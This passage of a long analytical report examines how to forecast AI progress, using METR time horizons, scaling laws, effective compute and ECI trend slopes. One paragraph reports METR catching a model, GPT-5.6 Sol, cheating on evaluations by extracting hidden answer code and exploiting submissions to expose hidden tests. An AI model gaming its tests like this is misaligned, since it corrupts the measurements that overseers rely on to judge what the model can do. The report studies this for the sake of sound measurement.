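Measurement error could account for much of the gap between Ord's prediction for Opus 4.5 and its measured 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for its 50% time horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the lower end, Ord's model predicts an 80% time horizon of 35 minutes, not far from 27. The 27-minute estimate is also uncertain. As METR explained in a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, both time horizons come from one two-parameter curve, so they aren't independent measurements. Extra successes on very long tasks can flatten that curve, which raises the 50% time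 horizon and lowers the 80% one.

Better results on short tasks can also lower the fitted time horizon. Changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its 50% time horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Error is a less convincing explanation for all three models, since they miss in the same direction. The four-to-six-fold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between the 50% and 80% time horizons also exceeds Ord's predicted gap of 3.1. A mixture of easier and harder tasks at each length would produce this pattern. For example, an agent might have a 50% time horizon of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each half. Its overall success rate would then be 50% at about three hours and 80% at about 40 minutes, a 4.5-fold gap.

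GPT-5's results on repeated attempts support this explanation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of latest estimates, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt carried the same random risk of failure per minute, six attempts at one of these tasks would all end the same way only 3% to 7% of the time.

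Ord's curve could still hold if failures come from fixed gaps in what an agent can do. A longer task has more steps, so it is more likely to include one the agent never manages. The agent would then reliably pass or reliably fail each task, while its average success over many tasks would still decline at a constant rate as tasks got longer. But the observed 80% time horizons are evidence against a constant rate, whether failures are random or come from fixed gaps, unless the gaps are much denser in some tasks than in others.

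OpenAI's internal figures provide a check using different tasks from METR's. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take two to four hours and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight, all without human intervention. If the second group's tasks are about twice as long, a constant failure rate predicts 0.46², or 21%, for that group. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and the same calculation predicts 5%. In both months, agents completed more of the longer tasks than predicted, which points the same way as METR's data. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because OpenAI measured its own agents and the two groups may contain different kinds of work.

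Adding a parameter k to Ord's formula gives 2^(−(t/h)^k). A k of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a smaller k means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's figures imply a k of about 0.44 in October and 0.47 in March, and Opus 4.5's two time horizons imply 0.48. The agreement between these values may be luck, but they are all well below 1, so the constant-rate assumption could be far off. For example, based only on Opus 4.5's 80% success rate at 27 minutes, Ord's model predicts 50% success at 84 minutes, while METR's estimate is 289 minutes.

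### What 99% reliability and year-long tasks would mean

Many jobs need a success rate above 80%, and the choice of curve matters far more at high reliability. Neither Ord's model nor METR's logistic formula gives a usable estimate of the 99% time horizon for Opus 4.5. Ord's model puts it at about four minutes, and METR's formula, with the steepness implied by Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% time horizons, puts it at about seven seconds.

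METR estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Its original suite had 170 tasks across all lengths. A model with a true success rate of 99% would be expected to fail only three of 300 tasks, and the standard error of its measured success rate would be about 0.6 percentage points. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the suite. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% time horizon of zero.

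It is unclear what a time horizon means for very long tasks, and more data wouldn't settle it. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes months involves other people. A three-year time horizon could mean that an AI can replace an employee on a three-year project, with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project unaided. METR has no tasks with repeated exchanges between an agent and a person, so its results don't support one reading over the other. Different reasonable ways of extending the suite to such lengths could therefore give quite different trends.

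Task length is also hard to measure because it depends on what counts as one task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A project that takes one person a year may also split into parts that people could do in parallel. Its length would then depend on how much of the work must happen in sequence, which nobody has measured for most large projects.

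### Where the suite runs out

Even the longest tasks in the current suite take far less than months. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's task suite that spring. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder. If a model's true success rate at that length is 50%, an estimate from five independent tasks has a standard error of 22 percentage points. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times for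 most of the longer tasks are also estimated rather than measured, which makes them less reliable.

Estimates near the ceiling can shift easily, as tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite.

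An evaluator can count such attempts as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. Depending on the treatment, Sol's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest value is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest. The longest task in the original suite took people 30 hours, so the two higher values depend on extrapolating the fitted curve past the length of nearly all the tasks. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what work a user could accept, but it may understate ability, because an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly.

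In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. Such tests can help researchers judge whether a model would speed up AI research, but five tasks are too few to extend a trend line.

METR updated the time-horizon plot on 20 November 2026, alongside *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report whose title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement.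 For example, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

The new tasks raise the maximum length the benchmark can measure, but their lengths are estimates, and adding them creates another break between versions. Costa's comparison of versions 1.0 and 1.1 suggested that the earlier revision had stretched the scale by about a fifth. That comparison is worth repeating for the new version before anyone infers a change of pace from the new plot.

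### Whether the fit produces the trend

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. *How to game the METR plot* claims that the logistic formula nearly guarantees this result. It applies the formula using only each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, ignoring which tasks each model passed. With the steepness fixed at 0.7 for every model, the formula still produces a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

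Others tested the claim by replacing the formula. A METR employee fitted success as a straight line against the logarithm of task length, and the time horizons still grew exponentially. Another reader estimated the success rate at each task length from nearby tasks only, without assuming a single overall curve, then kept the lengths at which a 50% success rate was statistically plausible. The intervals widened because distant tasks no longer contributed, but the trend was similar. The post's author accepted that the logistic fit probably didn't matter.

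A simpler calculation shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a suite's tasks run from one second to 30 hours and are spread evenly by doublings of length, with as many between one and two minutes as between one and two hours. The range covers about 17 doublings, so each contains about 6% of the tasks. Suppose also that a model passes every task shorter than its time horizon and fails every longer one, with no S-curve. Its score then rises by about 6 percentage points each time its time horizon doubles. If scores rise by the same number of points each year, the time horizon grows exponentially.

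Scores in this setup did not have to rise steadily. If the time horizon had grown by one hour a year, from one hour to two, three and four, the yearly gains in score would have shrunk from 6 points to 3.5 and then 2.5, and the suite could have detected that pattern. Kwa and colleagues also compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends on data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. The form of the trend is therefore a finding about models on these tasks, though it adds little to what their overall accuracy already shows.

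Converting accuracy to a time horizon magnifies small differences. One commenter on the post put the overall accuracy of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 at 66%, 70% and 75%. By those figures, a nine-point rise in accuracy became a threefold rise in the time horizon. The best models of 2025 mostly had time horizons between one and four hours, but only 14 of the original tasks were that long, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change a model's position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the six two-to-four-hour tasks, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained heavily on such contests could raise its model's time horizon without a comparable gain on other tasks.

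### Minutes or doublings

A different objection accepts the exponential and attributes part of it to people. The time someone needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with how hard they find it:

time ≈ e^(difficulty − ability)

Someone who has memorised the multiplication tables can multiply two small numbers in a second, but might need weeks with textbooks to solve a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour. If the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty, the logarithm of that time measures difficulty, and a model whose ability rises by the same amount each year will double its time horizon at regular intervals. Its progress would look exponential only because it is measured in human time.

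Research on human test-taking gives this some support. Completion times tend to spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, and a more able person tends to be faster by a roughly constant factor. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Familiarity with the code explains much of that gap, so the gap is a poor measure of how much more capable the maintainers are.

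Treating minutes as units of capability also gives odd results. On METR's corrected figures, the 50% time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, that gain is about one and a half times all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it is 1.3, about a tenth of the roughly 13 doublings from GPT-2, at two seconds, to Opus 4.5. Most people who used both Opus models would find the smaller ratio more believable. But their impressions are weak evidence, because people may perceive ability roughly logarithmically, as they do loudness.

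Time still has a good claim to be the natural unit of work. It has a true zero, employers pay for it by the hour, and it allows comparisons between models that share no useful benchmark. The newsletter Understanding AI compared GPT-2's task length of two seconds with GPT-5's of about three hours and concluded that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder". That word assumes that task length measures difficulty, which the human-difficulty argument disputes. "Longer" would be safe, and length may be what matters to someone deciding what to delegate. An agent that can do a day's work instead of a morning's changes how people organise a project, whatever the right scale of capability is.

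How well task length works as a measure depends on the kind of task, though. METR reported that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's success. METR also cautioned that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work an AI can automate. An agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

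Who is timed can affect the trend as well as the level. If METR replaced its contractors with experts who were ten times as fast on every task, all time horizons would shrink to a tenth and the doubling time would stay the same. But experts may gain more on long tasks, where knowing a codebase saves more searching. Suppose they were 5 times as fast on one-hour tasks and 18 times as fast on 16-hour tasks. A model whose time horizon rose from one hour to 16 hours, based on the contractors' times, would have gained four doublings. Based on the experts' times, its horizon would have risen from 12 minutes to 53, or just over two doublings.

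## Using training compute as the proxy

Developers plan training compute well ahead, because they have to order chips and build data centres before they can use them. A forecaster can therefore estimate the compute behind models that don't exist yet, and some long-range forecasts start from compute for this reason. But compute, as an input, becomes a proxy for progress only through a chain with two links:

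training compute → training loss → benchmark score

Training compute is closely related to loss, the model's error in predicting text, when developers train their models well. Loss is fairly closely related to average benchmark scores across many tasks, but only loosely related to scores on many individual tasks.

### From compute to loss

The most widely used formula for the first link comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use it with these constants:

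loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The loss can't fall below the constant 1.69, because no model could predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a compute budget fixes the product of N and D but not the split between them. With the best split, the gap between the loss and 1.69 shrinks in proportion to F^−0.154, where F is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap, and halving the gap takes about 90 times the compute.

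Developers often choose not to use the most efficient split of compute between model size and training data, because smaller models cost less to run. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but a run with the best split would reach the same loss with about half as much. Comparing models by raw compute would therefore understate the quality of this model's training method. Some analysts instead use the compute that a run with the best split would have needed to reach the same loss.

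Early estimates of the best way to split compute between parameters and data disagreed. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced much of the disagreement to the handling of small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how much the results depend on tuning, the search for good training settings such as the learning rate. They fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions on models of up to 268 million. With 4 settings tried at each size, they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

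Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The relationship between compute and loss therefore describes the best model that can be trained with a given amount of compute, and a badly tuned small model may do much worse. Even with good tuning, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and the models in these experiments were far smaller than commercial ones.

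### From loss to benchmark scores

David Owen tested how well training compute predicts benchmark scores. His data, summarised in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), covered 11 architectures at 36 sizes and spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. He estimated each model's loss from its parameters and data, then calculated the compute needed to reach that loss with the best split between parameters and data. He fitted an S-shaped curve from this compute to benchmark score, leaving out the largest models, and used it to predict their scores.

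Predictions of average scores on two broad collections of tasks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, missed by about 6 percentage points when extrapolated across one order of magnitude of training compute, and errors grew over longer extrapolations. The method also needed some models that already did fairly well, because near-zero scores give little indication of where the steep part of the curve begins. Single tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but a minority had far larger ones.

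Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 2025 analysis counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a sudden S-shaped rise counted as a failure. Owen fitted S-curves, and his best results were for averages across tasks. Averaging hides a lot of irregularity. If ten tasks each jump from 0% to 100% at a different loss, their average rises in steps of ten points. Averaging therefore makes an index easier to forecast, but it is little help in predicting when models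 will manage one particular kind of work.

Results also depend on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one research group's models showed a clean trend, while another's got better and then worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better for a task.

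The choice of training data may explain much of this. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues relied on other researchers' finding that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if their architectures differ. This would make the second link reliable only among models trained on the same dataset. Developers change their data with every generation, so a relation fitted to the models of 2023 could shift by 2026 even if loss still depends on compute in the same way. Specialised models show a similar problem. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that loss fell steadily as models of chemical structures grew, but their performance varied widely between tasks.

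### Effective compute

A newer model can be much more capable than an older one trained with the same compute, because it usually benefits from better algorithms and data. Effective compute expresses these gains as an equivalent increase in training compute. If a new method needs only a third of the compute to match an old one, a model trained with the new method has effective compute equal to three times its actual FLOP count.

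Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, related capability C to training compute F with a straight line on a logarithmic axis:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability C rises with the log of training compute F when the method is fixed, and the intercept b is the quality of the method. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by A, then C = k × ln(A × F) + b₀, which raises the intercept from b₀ to b₀ + k × ln A and leaves the slope unchanged.

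They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training method. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, or about nine ECI points. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

That factor is very uncertain, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family had a k of 0.20, which implies a fourfold yearly saving, while the Llama 3.1 family had a k of 0.12, which implies about twentyfold. With statistical error included, the estimates ranged from no saving to fiftyfold. Each family had only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed.

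The formula also roughly splits past progress between compute and better methods. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which contributes 0.168 × ln 4.1, or 0.24 units a year. Adding 0.30 for better methods (b) gives 0.54, close to the observed 0.55. This match does not independently confirm the formula, because b is defined as the progress that compute does not explain.

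### Savings that grow with size

If b rises while k stays fixed, the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor at every scale. For example, if b rises by 0.168, a model needs about 2.7 times less compute for the same capability, whether the old method used 10^21 FLOP or 10^25. A change in k changes the slope of the line, so the saving varies along it.

Suppose loss above its floor falls as F^−0.050 under an old method and as F^−0.055 under a new one, with equal constants in front. (If capability means −ln(loss), these exponents are the two values of k.) The methods reach equal loss when

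F_old^0.050 = F_new^0.055, so F_old = F_new^1.1

The saving is F_old/F_new, which equals F_new^0.1.

| Compute with the new method | Compute the old method needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP | 126-fold |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.00 × 10^25 FLOP | 200-fold |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.16 × 10^27 FLOP | 316-fold |

Starting from the old method's compute gives smaller savings for the same two curves, 81-fold at 10^21 FLOP and 187-fold at 10^25 FLOP. The assumption of equal constants matters even more, because it makes the curves cross at 1 FLOP, where no model exists. If they crossed at 10^21 FLOP instead, there would be no saving at that point and a 2.5-fold saving at 10^25 FLOP. The only result common to both crossing points is that the saving grows 2.5-fold between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.

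If developers adopt the new method once and then raise compute 4.1-fold a year, the saving relative to the old method grows by about 15% a year (4.1^0.1 = 1.15). An analyst who measured the saving every year would mistake this growth for steady algorithmic progress, although nobody had improved the algorithm since the first year.

Sevilla (2024), in *Some open questions of AI forecasting*, asked how far wrong the usual assumption that better algorithms save the same fraction of compute at every scale might be. His counterexample was Chinchilla's way of splitting compute between parameters and data, which helps more as models get larger. Ho and colleagues likewise wrote that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they lacked the data to check and assumed equal rates in their estimates.

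Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find which innovations explained an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They first removed individual improvements from a small transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Most improvements had cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes since the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, cut compute 7.9-fold at this small size. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, so the improvements overlapped.

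They then trained each architecture at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how loss fell with compute:

| Architecture | Loss above its floor falls as |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | F^−0.093 |
| Transformer without the tested improvements made since 2017 | F^−0.089 |
| LSTM | F^−0.067 |

Later refinements to the transformer barely changed the exponent k, so they mostly raised b. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer did change k, and the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the gain from Chinchilla's split of compute between parameters and data. That gain first shrinks and then grows as compute increases, so it depends on scale but doesn't amount to a simple change in k.

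Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed 352-fold, Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and data cut it 3.7-fold, and the changes whose effect is the same at any scale cut it 2.6-fold. The total saving is about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and Chinchilla's split account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Because the savings from those two depend on scale, the total at 10^16 FLOP might be only about 20-fold.

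The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The extrapolation covers more than four orders of magnitude of compute, and changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. This range keeps the curves' values fixed at 10^16 FLOP, which is within the range of the experiments. Fixing their values at one FLOP instead widens the range to between 17 and 2.16 million, for the reason the toy example shows.

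Better tuning might also narrow the gap between the transformer and the LSTM, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes and kept most other settings fixed. Their models are within or below the range of sizes where Lourie, Cho and colleagues needed hundreds of settings to get an accurate scaling law. The transformer's exponent agrees with other published estimates, but there is little research on LSTM scaling to check the LSTM's exponent against.

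Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes models trained with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, which is again less than the product of the two separate gains. The gains from data may also be smaller for larger models, because they have more capacity to absorb poor text.

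Other innovations seem to save more compute at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two estimates for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. One study estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP, and another estimates a 20-fold saving at 10^20. The amounts differ, but both studies find that the saving grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant twofold saving.

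Effective compute therefore depends on the method it is measured against. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' calculations, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to ordinary transformers, over which its saving is a constant twofold. Similar published figures may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how long compute needs take to halve, all between six and eight months, and argues that two concern training while the third concerns the cost of running a model.

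The main risk in forecasting is treating algorithmic progress as a separate source of progress that would continue if compute stopped growing. Using figures from Gundlach and colleagues that differ somewhat from their revised ones, Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute actually grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. It also pointed out that larger compute budgets may allow methods nobody has yet been able to test, so past gains at fixed compute could understate future ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that relaxing the usual assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

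### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. It has two main assumptions. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × F. And researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, with compute E, at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures the return to more experiments and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives A's growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate can stay constant only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ. A's growth rate therefore settles at λ/β times E's.

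Suppose training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate, g. Then

growth rate of the time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

where ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon for a 1% rise in effective compute. Between 2019 and 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. Under the model, ε must then have been constant too, and if it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

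Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε at about 0.454, and they cite a value of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, increasing training compute tenfold without changing the algorithms would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Increasing compute tenfold for both training and experiments would make it 7.7 times as long, because the extra experiments would also improve the algorithms.

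They tested whether ε is constant on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share a training method. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within the groups they compared, or 95% after correcting for departures from the best split of compute. This moderately supports a constant ε, but they inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models. A constant ε also fits other theories, so the test can't confirm the account of how algorithms improve.

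The model bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025, which imply that compute growth slows after about 2028. It then predicts a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it predicts that horizon seven years later than under simple extrapolation.

The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone comes longer after the slowdown begins. If the time horizon doubles every seven months until the start of 2028 and every 14 months afterwards, a milestone that the old trend would reach in early 2029 is delayed by one year, and one it would reach in early 2031 is delayed by three. Since 80% time horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% ones, they reach any given length about 16 months later on the old trend. On the slower trend, that gap grows to about 32 months.

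The delays are longer if the gains from compute are levelling off. With ε falling as compute rises, the delay to a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability went from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made less difference. If the number of researchers kept growing as before, halving compute growth would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% rather than 50%.

The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research by doing the researchers' work. If they do, the forecast could be far too slow. The model is also based on one steady past trend, which is open to doubt. Ho and colleagues note that the time horizon's doubling time may have dropped from seven months to four in 2024. If so, the ratio between the two growth rates has already changed, unless compute growth sped up in the same proportion.

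Moore's law suggests a different objection. Transistor counts grew at a steady exponential rate for decades, although investment in the industry grew less evenly. In one informal analysis of data up to 2010, calendar time fitted transistor counts slightly better than cumulative investment did, and both fitted better than yearly revenue and investment. A forecaster in 1990 who adjusted the trend for slower spending would probably have done worse than one who simply extended it. On this view, many factors speed up or slow down a trend, such as better chips helping engineers design the next ones, so moderate changes in one input tend to have little noticeable effect.

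This is a fair reason to avoid small adjustments, but a weaker reason to ignore a large and lasting slowdown. Even defenders of the straight line accept that it would break if investment collapsed, so a smaller fall should bend it at least a little. The analogy with chipmaking is also imperfect. Chipmakers learn from everything they have produced, so cumulative investment is a natural input for them, whereas a language model's loss depends on the compute in its own training run.

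While investment grows steadily, it is hard to tell whether progress follows yearly investment, cumulative investment or time. If yearly investment doubles every year, cumulative investment soon doubles every year as well, and all three explanations fit equally well. Their predictions differ only when growth stops. Suppose yearly investment goes 1, 2, 4, 8 and then stays at 8. If progress follows yearly investment, it stops at once. If it follows cumulative investment, it slows over several years, as the total grows by 53%, 35% and then 26%. If it follows time, it continues at the same rate. Compute grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so data from those years can do little to show which of these AI progress will follow.

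### What training compute leaves out

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take nearly all of a language model's compute. Since late 2024, developers have also put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and into letting models reason at length before they reply. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models is roughly equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute, but reasoning models need much more computation per answer.

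OpenAI's models show how much this can weaken the link between training compute and capability. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI scaled up pretraining instead, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found the model disappointing.

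On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scored 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. With k at 0.168, a gain that large from training compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute. The formula can fit this result if the whole gain is assigned to b, or more than the whole gain if GPT-5 did use less training compute than GPT-4.5. But b then includes both better algorithms and the additional computation GPT-5 uses for each answer, which its users pay for every time.

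A forecaster could add a term for the compute a model uses to answer. On some mathematics benchmarks, reasoning models' scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens they use, so this term might have the same form as the one for training. Reinforcement learning would also need its own term, but it has no public formula comparable to Chinchilla's. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on model size, because a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, but describes the evidence as inconclusive.

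Developers increasingly withhold the data needed to fit such terms. Costa's audit of 62 systems found no training compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven systems had both. A line fitted to those seven can't separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, data or effort at answering time, all of which improved together.

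Outside estimates of training compute fill some of the gaps but add their own errors. If an estimate is too high by a factor of three, the formula underestimates b by 0.18 units, or more than four ECI points, which is about four months of progress at the recent pace. Release dates don't need to be estimated because they are public for every model, which makes them an obvious alternative to compute as a predictor.

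The systems with known compute are also mostly open-weight models and older closed ones, so anyone who fits k to them has to assume that the same k holds for the newest closed models, where reinforcement learning and long reasoning matter most.

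## Testing whether the trend has one slope

A forecaster who plots a proxy against release dates and extends the line assumes that the trend has one slope. This means that the ECI rises by the same number of points every year, and that time horizons, plotted on a logarithmic axis, take the same number of days to double each time. Forecasters can test both assumptions against data, but even steady progress looks erratic over short periods.

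The analyst should first choose a version of the data and a rule for which models to include. The usual rule includes only models that beat every earlier score when they were released. The analyst then measures the slope over windows of several lengths, compares windows that don't overlap, and estimates how much measurement error alone could change each slope. Last, the analyst fits a bent or curved line. A line with more parameters always fits better, so the improvement counts as evidence that the slope changed only if it is larger than chance would produce.

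### Points a year on the ECI

Epoch AI publishes the scores and dates of record-setting models, with data up to 1 September 2026. The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the time window used.

| Window | Length | Rise | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, August to October 2025 | 61 days | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, October to November 2025 | 42 days | 2.77 | 24 |
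| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, August 2025 to June 2026 | 306 days | 12.48 | 15 |

Epoch later scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, which extends the longest window to September 2026 and gives about 16 points a year.

The rates over the two short windows depend mostly on release dates. The record score stays flat between releases, while developers improve models that outsiders can't yet test, and jumps when a company chooses to release one. If Google had released Gemini 3 Pro a month earlier, the rate in the second window would have been 92 points a year. If Google had waited another month, GPT-5.2 Pro would have come out first with a higher score, and Gemini 3 Pro would never have entered the series. Moving Claude Fable 5's release by a month in either direction would change the rate over the longest window only to about 14 or 17 points a year.

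Errors in the scores also matter more over short windows. For two models released a time L apart, with independent errors σ₁ and σ₂ in their scores,

error in slope = √(σ₁² + σ₂²) / L

The same errors in the scores therefore change the estimated annual rate about seven times as much over 42 days as over 306. GPT-5 adds no error, because it is one of the scale's two anchors. GPT-5 Pro's 90% interval runs from 148.9 to 152.5, so the rate in the first window could be from −7 to 15 points a year. Claude Fable 5 has a wider interval, 159.3 to 165.8, but the resulting range of rates over ten months is narrower, at 11 to 19 points a year. Revisions to the index have a similar effect. Scores from Epoch's earlier edition, with data to December 2025, give rates of 2 and 32 points a year for the two short windows.

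Longer windows that don't overlap are a better test of whether the slope has changed:

| Records | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 | June to December 2024 | 26 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | December 2024 to August 2025 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 15 |

GPT-4's 90% interval is consistent with a slope of 0 to 7 points a year in the first of these windows, which is below the 11 to 19 in the last one, so a single slope since March 2023 is hard to defend. The rise of 26 points a year in late 2024 looks more like a jump than a sustained rate, and it coincides with the release of o1-mini and o1, which were among the first reasoning models.

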